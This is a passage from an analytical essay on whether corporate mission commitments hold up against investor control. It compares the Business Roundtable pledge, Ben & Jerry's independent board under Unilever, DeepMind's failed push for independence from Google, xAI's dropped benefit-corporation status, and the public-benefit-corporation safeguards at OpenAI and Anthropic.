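In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita then read the governing documents of more than 100 of the companies. Many had updated their governance guidelines since signing, but they had generally not raised the status of other stakeholders, and most of the guidelines still put shareholders first. Directors' pay still depended heavily on the share price. When shareholders asked some of the companies how they would carry out the statement, most answered that it did not require them to change anything.

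The fact that the companies left their guidelines unchanged is fairly good evidence that the pledge was mostly public relations. A company that had really decided to accept lower profits for other people's benefit would want its directors to know they were allowed to do so. Still, a defender could say that the companies already treated their workers and customers well, and so had nothing to change. Documents are also an imperfect guide to conduct, because a company can treat its suppliers fairly without mentioning them in its guidelines.

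OpenAI and Anthropic compare favorably with the signatories because they did much more than sign a statement. They put their missions in binding documents and gave bodies outside the ordinary shareholders the power to choose directors. It is harder to tell whether rules like these survive a conflict with the people who control the money, but three other companies' experiences offer some evidence.

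### Ben & Jerry's: a board without the money

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it famous for its left-wing politics as well as its ice cream. In 2000 they sold it to Unilever, a consumer goods company, for $326 million. The sale agreement set up an independent board to protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and could appoint the chief executive after consulting that board.

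The board mostly chose its own members, much as Anthropic's trustees do, and it could sue Unilever for breaking the agreement. On paper, it was hard to abolish. The arrangement worked reasonably well for about 20 years, perhaps because the company's political campaigns helped ice cream sales or at least did not hurt them.

Things changed in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Some American states sold their Unilever shares or threatened to. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that would keep selling in the territory. Ben & Jerry's board sued, but a judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled. In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of stopping it from speaking publicly about Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, because of the company's activism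 and without the consultation the agreement required. Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying the company had lost its independence.

That December, Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, which took over Ben & Jerry's. Magnum's management introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which removed the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, Anuradha Mittal, and two other long-serving members. Mittal had refused to resign under pressure. Good governance was probably not the only aim, since Magnum introduced the limit in the middle of a dispute and it removed the leading critic, though a nine-year limit is not unreasonable in itself and many companies have something similar.

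The founders gave up little for the independent board, because they had already sold their shares at a good price when it began work. Unilever also gave up little at first, since promising the board helped win over founders who were reluctant to sell. The board became a problem for Unilever only when it wanted to do something that hurt the rest of the business. Unilever then faced some legal fees and bad publicity for undoing the board's influence, which a company of that size could easily withstand.

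Anthropic's Trust has one important advantage over the Ben & Jerry's board. It elects a majority of the whole company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, whereas the Ben & Jerry's board was protecting a small subsidiary from an owner that controlled its money and managers. The Ben & Jerry's conflict is still a relevant comparison because of how it developed. Without repealing the agreement, Unilever could sell part of the business, replace a manager or tighten the rules on who could serve on the board, and the board had to go to court each time.

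### DeepMind: asking for independence after the sale

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, believed AI might become extremely powerful and wanted protection against its misuse. Google agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, similar to those that nonprofits use. They argued that a single company should not control powerful AI. Google turned them down, and DeepMind's leaders told staff in spring 2021 that the talks were over. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put Hassabis in charge of the result, which tied the laboratory even more closely to Google's products.

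In 2015 Altman wanted somebody other than Google to build AI first, and Musk was very worried about DeepMind. At the time, DeepMind's founders were also worried about Google's control and were trying to limit it from inside the company.

Google could refuse to give DeepMind independence without losing anything because it owned the whole company. It also funded DeepMind, which lost £477 million in 2019. Google's parent company wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. The founders could have threatened to leave, but they would have had to find that much money elsewhere and would probably have lost many of their staff. Their best chance to demand independence was before they sold the company, when Google still needed their agreement.

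The DeepMind founders' attempt to gain independence from Google is moderately good evidence of their sincerity, even though it failed. They pursued it for several years, mostly in private and against Google's wishes, so a desire for good publicity does not explain it. The main rival explanation is that they wanted more power, since they would have had fewer people above them at an independent DeepMind. A structure with outside trustees would also have limited their power, but they might have accepted that in exchange for no longer reporting to Google.

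The founders' decision to stay is harder to interpret. If they thought it dangerous for one company to control AI but kept building it for that company, they had either changed their minds or decided that their presence made Google safer. The second reason is another version of the lesser-evil claim. It may be true, but it would justify staying after almost any defeat.

### xAI: a promise that disappeared quietly

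Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 and registered it as a benefit corporation. CNBC examined state records and reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by 9 May 2024. The company had not announced the change.

Under Nevada law, dropping the status required two-thirds of the stockholders' votes. Musk controlled the company, and the other stockholders had invested to make money, so nobody with a vote had a reason to object. Members of the public, whom the status was supposed to benefit, had no say and did not know it was being dropped.

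The change did Musk no visible harm. Later that month, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion, so he does not seem to have lost any important investors over it. They may even have asked for the change, though there is no public evidence that they did. The timing was also remarkable because he was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its original mission. The two cases are not equivalent, since a nonprofit that has taken donations owes the public more than a private company with a benefit clause does. But someone who thought legal commitments to the public were important would at least have explained why his own company no longer needed one.

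OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to do the same. Both are Delaware PBCs, which since 2020 have by default been able to become ordinary companies if the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. OpenAI would also need the Foundation's written approval to change its mission. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% would be enough to win a general stockholder vote on the default terms. But the board would have to propose the change first, and the Trust elects four of its seven directors. The main obstacle for the founders would therefore be a refusal by those four directors.
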